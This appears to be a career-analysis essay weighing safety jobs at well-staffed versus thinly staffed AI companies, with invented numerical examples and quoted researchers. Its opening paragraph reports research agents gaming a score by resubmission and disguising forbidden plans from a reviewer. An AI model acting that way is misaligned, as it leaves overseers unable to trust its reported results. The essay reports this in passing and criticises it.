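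The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Usually they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. According to the study, its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the tests.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment required access to the unreleased version, which is one thing a researcher gains by working at Anthropic.

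Whether this makes human judgement scarcer or extra researchers less necessary depends on what the judgement is about. The team started 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no difference. So choosing a promising training method may no longer require an experienced person. But humans chose the failures and benchmarks, and that choice mattered, because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A new or rare failure has no benchmark for the agents to work on. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. The results also may not apply to problems where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

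If agents took over tasks that fill 60 per cent of a safety researcher's time, she could do 2.5 times as much of the rest. On the logarithmic curve, this would barely change the value of adding one more researcher, because each researcher would do more work but each unit of work would add less. A staff of 119 would do the work of about 298, and the next person would add ln 301 − ln 298.5 = 0.0083, the same as before. An extra researcher would be worth less if the list of problems were short and agents could soon finish it, and more if better tests kept revealing new problems for the agents to fix.

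For failures that already have good benchmarks, automation strengthens the case for joining the thinly staffed company. In the first section's example, the researcher added 1.8 units at Anthropic, where others would have done 80 per cent of her work. If colleagues with agents would have done 95 per cent of it, she adds only 10 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.45. At xAI there may be nobody else to run the agents, and she could use the code and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues have published. If agents made up for some of the colleagues she lacked and raised her output from 6 units to 8, she would add 8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 2.16. She would still need a capable model, computing power and permission to retrain Grok, and agents would not raise the 30 per cent chance that xAI used the result.

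## How do a person's seniority and skills change the answer?

The same two offers can rank differently for a 24-year-old fresh from a training programme and a 40-year-old known throughout the field. The younger researcher still needs people who can tell her which problems are worth her time, while the older one may arrive with permission to hire her own staff and terms she agreed before signing.

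In a forum discussion about jobs at OpenAI, one commenter argued that a person with good general skills who worries about AI probably contributes most by supporting someone with good research judgement. The commenter tentatively thought that Anthropic had more people with such judgement than OpenAI, especially after a wave of safety staff left OpenAI. A newcomer to xAI's team of two or three in 2025 would have had very few colleagues to choose from.

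Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that tries to work out why models do what they do, describes a similar situation there. He told 80,000 Hours that a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and that most safety staff have their effect by supporting those people. The staff show that a technique works, make it cheaper, or write the code so that a busy decision-maker only has to accept it. At a company with no such senior person, a junior researcher could do all of this well and still have nobody to take it further.

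A researcher can become senior quickly. Nanda joined DeepMind to do his own research, but the team's leader stepped down a few months later and he took over. He was 26 and had been in his field for about four years. He attributes his quick rise mostly to luck and to having joined a tiny field just before it grew.

### A worked example

Suppose a junior and a senior researcher both do implementation work that no other company can use. The first section's formula then reduces to the product of three numbers, which are again invented.

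| | Output | Share not otherwise done | Chance of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, crowded company | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Junior, thinly staffed company | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Senior, crowded company | 30 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Senior, thinly staffed company | 25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.75 |

The junior researcher adds five times as much at the crowded company, while the senior one adds 25 per cent more at the thinly staffed one. They differ because the senior researcher loses less by going to the thinly staffed company. She keeps 83 per cent of her output there, compared with the junior's 40 per cent, and is three times as likely to get her work used. Her larger output doesn't explain the difference, because tripling anyone's output at both companies leaves the ranking unchanged.

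Neither advantage alone would be enough for the junior researcher. If she kept 83 per cent of her output but still had a 10 per cent chance of her work being used, she would add 0.75 at the thinly staffed company. If the chance were 30 per cent but her output stayed at 4, she would add 1.08. Both figures are below 1.8. With both advantages she would add 2.25 and should go.

On these figures, the thinly staffed company is the better choice when:

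chance of use there > 0.2 ÷ share of her output that she keeps

(The 0.2 is 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9.) The chance that the thinly staffed company uses the researcher's work has to exceed 0.5 for the junior researcher and 0.24 for the senior one. So the junior researcher should move only if the thinly staffed company is almost as ready to use her work as the crowded one, and a company that ready would hardly be careless. The senior researcher's assumed chance of 0.3 is not far above her threshold, and she could easily have overestimated it.

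The example also assumes that others would do 70 per cent of either woman's work at the crowded company if she were not there. That figure may be too high for the senior researcher, because few people can lead a team. If others would do only half of her work, she adds 9 there and should stay. The figure may be too low for the junior researcher, but the thinly staffed company would be the better choice for her only if others would do more than 94 per cent of her work at the crowded one.

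The product leaves out a senior researcher's effect on other people's work. Nanda thinks he has much more effect by making 10 to 20 other researchers better than by working alone. Suppose the senior researcher makes ten colleagues at the crowded company 10 per cent more productive, and each produces 10 units. That adds 10 units, worth 1.8 after the same multiplications, and raises her total there to 7.2, above the 6.75 at the thinly staffed company. But if the thinly staffed company lets her hire three people who produce 4 units each, they add 3.24 and raise her total there to about 10. Her best choice could therefore depend on whether she is allowed to hire, and few junior researchers would be.

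Published research, the displacement chain, any difference in how dangerous the two companies' models are, and the job's effect on the researcher would also change these totals.

### Skills that suit a careless company

The interviewer asked Nanda whether a safety-minded person should work at the safest company or the most reckless one. He answered that at a company with little interest in safety, he expects certain people to have a big impact and many others to have very little. He described the people who would do well:

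- They have experience of getting things done in organisations.
- They notice opportunities and create their own.
- They can work happily with people they disagree with on important questions, without gritting their teeth every day.
- They think independently. Nanda finds it hard to hold a view that nobody around him shares, and he advises anyone no better at this than he is to stay away.

Technical talent isn't on the list, presumably because a company wouldn't hire someone without it. So a brilliant researcher who needs her colleagues to agree with her might do worse at xAI than a good one who doesn't.

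The kind of technical skill also matters. DeepMind has a small engineering team whose only job is to speed up its safety researchers, and Nanda says that a good engineer can contribute a lot there without knowing much about research. Such help adds more on a large team. An engineer who makes 30 researchers 5 per cent faster adds the work of 1.5 researchers, but on a team of three she adds only 0.15 of a researcher's work. At the thinly staffed company she would do better to install safeguards herself, using published methods.

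A safety researcher needs to know which methods a company will accept. Nanda says decision-makers ask whether a technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run, and how much work it is to build in. A monitor, a separate program that reads a model's output and flags dangerous answers, affects few other people's work. A technique that changes the model's internal calculations affects everyone who shares that code, and they may resist it even if it takes almost no computing power. Academic papers often don't check how many harmless requests a monitor would block, so a researcher straight from university could easily propose something no product team would accept.

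At a careless company, Nanda would start with work that people there already want, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking. Once the monitor is running, the researcher can extend it to look for more dangerous behaviour. Nanda thinks the equilibrium argument, by which the company would have set up such a monitor anyway, overestimates how well companies spot their own opportunities. He expects staff at a company without a safety team to wait until a problem is urgent and then use the most familiar fix, usually more training examples, which he doubts would work against deception. An experienced researcher who sees the problem coming and has an alternative ready adds something the company would not otherwise have had in time.

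### What the job does to the researcher

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that what somebody learns early in her career can matter more than what she achieves, because a junior employee's direct effect is usually small and she has decades left to use her skills.

A thinly staffed company can still teach a beginner a great deal. Nanda says that finding one's way around a huge codebase written by hundreds of people is a skill that matters a lot at a technology company, and he expects AI to take longer to automate it. An outstanding researcher can manage without this skill, but it is hard to learn outside such companies. A beginner could learn it at xAI or Meta as well as at Anthropic. Judging which research is worth doing is harder to learn alone, because a badly chosen project may take months to fail, while faulty code fails within minutes or hours, and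 a beginner may not know why the project failed.

A ban on publication would also hurt her more than it would hurt a senior colleague. Nanda calls a paper a portable credential, because later employers can judge it no matter where the author worked. A senior researcher already has papers to show, but a junior one could leave after two years with nothing an outsider can read. Outside mentors could partly make up for her isolation, though confidentiality would prevent her from showing them much of her work.

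Opposing a manager is also harder for a junior employee. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours article stood up to a bullying manager at a news company when they were 23. The company eventually dismissed the manager, but the commenter called the experience the hardest thing they had ever done and quit straight afterwards. Another commenter represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company and, after some intimidating meetings, became afraid to speak up again. Neither case concerned AI, but a lone safety researcher would have to object many times.

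She might also stop wanting to object. A campaigner for a pause in AI development predicted on the EA Forum that at most one in ten researchers who joined an AI company to make it safer would succeed. The others would adopt the company's values or have too little influence to matter. This estimate has very little evidence behind it, and nobody had counted what happened to AI researchers. The campaigner had once looked into placing people who cared about wild animals in American government agencies, but gave up the idea after some interviews and a look at historical cases. One commenter replied that many people who took well-paid jobs in order to donate seemed to have kept their values, and guessed that the share was well above 10 per cent. That was also an impression, and the aims of an employer such as a bank may be easier to ignore than those of an AI company.

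Even if the figure of one in ten is accurate, it is mainly a reason not to join any AI company. If the risk is the same at both companies, it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose a researcher who loses her priorities contributes nothing. The senior researcher should still prefer the thinly staffed company if her chance of keeping her priorities there is at least 80 per cent of her chance at the well-staffed one, for example 72 per cent compared with 90.

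It is unclear which company would change her views more. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete change of mind is unlikely because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously, but that is less reassuring for a company that doesn't. At xAI, though, she would know that she disagreed with the people around her. At Anthropic, most of her colleagues would share her worries and also believe that building Claude is a good response to them, and she could more easily adopt that belief without noticing. In a comment on Carlsmith's account of his move, an Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they were more concerned about the influence of their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

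People may not notice how working at a company has changed their views until they have left. The commenter who recommended supporting good researchers had a friend at OpenAI who had concluded, after a lot of thought, that the work was good. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at the concerns they had dismissed.

Others keep their views for years. David Robinson worked on safety at OpenAI for more than three years, then resigned and called its safety culture broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He thought he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the company's pace. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February. These departures show that some insiders resist,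 but not how many don't, because employees who gradually stop worrying have no reason to announce it.

### Training first and moving later

The junior researcher could start at the crowded company and leave once she has enough experience. Suppose three years there would make her as productive as the senior researcher. Over six years she would add:

- 2.2 units if she went straight to the thinly staffed company and did not improve
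- 21.6 units if she spent all six years at the crowded company
- 25.7 units if she spent three years at the crowded company and then three at the thinly staffed one.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the training, and the move adds only about 4 units. She would also find it harder to leave by then. 80,000 Hours warns that AI companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees leave later than they think they should. Three years is also a long time in this field. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team less than a year after setting it up.

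Nanda's career comes closest to this plan. He did three internships in AI safety, joined Anthropic as the fourth member of Chris Olah's interpretability team, and later moved to DeepMind. But a team of four is small, so he may have gained more from working with Olah than from the size of the staff. DeepMind also isn't thinly staffed.

Other well-known moves have been between companies with large safety teams. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Prominent moves from a large safety team to xAI or Meta are hard to find, so there is little evidence that people who plan to make such a move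 later actually do.

Experience at a thinly staffed company can also lead to a safety job elsewhere. Devin Kim, who is suing xAI, led work on tools for training Grok before he became president of the Center for AI Safety, according to the center. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. The page encourages employees of AI companies to seek career advice, so its examples are naturally people who did well.

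### Joining with others

A group that moves together can reach a critical mass that one newcomer would not. Meta tried something like this in June 2026, when it recruited the three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and other members of their team. They had built tools to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them and to block dangerous behaviour, and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI.

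The AI safety team that Meta hired had much of what a lone researcher lacks. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that one founder, Dawn Song, became a vice-president of AI research. An internal memo called keeping Meta's systems safe "foundational". According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Song and Bo Li were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the superintelligence unit, and Sanmi Koyejo was to report to the head of Meta's older research laboratory.

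Four months later Meta let them go. Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires* reported that a Meta spokesman blamed "clashing work styles" and said the company was still committed to work on safety and alignment. That is only Meta's account, and the founders may have disagreed with the company about safety, products or who made decisions. Song's job also covered much more than safety. Still, the case shows that colleagues, senior titles and clear reporting lines don't guarantee that a safety team will last even half a year.

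A disadvantage of hiring researchers as a group is that they may all leave at once. Suppose five people join separately and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five leave is about a quarter of one per cent. If they instead join under a single arrangement that has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing, the company has a 30 per cent chance of losing them all. Researchers who coordinate their applications but sign separate contracts would avoid some of this risk.

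### Terms before joining and conditions for leaving

Suppose the senior researcher expects a 30 per cent chance that her work will be used if the thinly staffed company keeps its promises about computing power and authority, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. She needs an overall chance of 24 per cent to prefer that company, so she has to be at least 70 per cent sure that it will keep its promises.

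An AI company may not keep its promises to a new researcher. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power that the company had publicly promised. Reporting lines can also change. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Anyone who had joined expecting to report to Heidecke then needed a new manager. A researcher's safest terms are those the company has to meet before she starts, such as approving her first two hires or giving her access to the model she will test. A junior applicant probably couldn't get either, but she can ask what happened to her future manager's last few recommendations.

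Carlsmith had an agreement with Anthropic about public writing, and if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, or in the way he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He was less strict about money. When a reader asked why someone who would help shape Claude should own shares in Anthropic, he agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and freedom. He would give them up later if he changed his mind. Another commenter said that an employee who owns shares is more persuasive when she argues for a costly safety measure, because she will lose money too.

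One reader of *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that a recruit could also live on much less than her salary, keep friends outside the company, and plan how to check whether her views were changing. She could say publicly what would make her consider leaving and what would definitely make her leave.

A fixed term is simpler. In *Career Update*, Carlini (March 2025) announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic "for a year". He apparently stayed well past the year, since Willison, who blogs about software and AI, listed him among the Anthropic staff reported to be meeting American officials in mid-2026. He may have had excellent reasons to stay. But a fixed term only makes a researcher reconsider, and by then she has colleagues and unfinished projects to leave behind.

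Another researcher, who had moved from Redwood Research to Anthropic, delayed a planned review for that second reason but later published one. They had underestimated how useful it was to see how hundreds of employees used AI agents, and overestimated how much easier their experiments would be at Anthropic. They blamed a rather unproductive year largely on not finding projects based on good enough ideas. They decided to stay but work more closely with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris at Redwood. This suggests that even researchers at well-staffed companies may find the best research guidance elsewhere.

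The senior researcher in the example could base her condition on the 24 per cent threshold, and leave the thinly staffed company if it used less than a quarter of what she produced. But she should allow for bad luck. If she proposes eight safeguards in her first year and each has a 30 per cent chance of adoption, there is still about a one in four chance that the company adopts one or none. If she left only after two such years in a row, the chance of leaving by mistake would fall to about 7 per cent, but she would lose an extra year if the company really was ignoring her.
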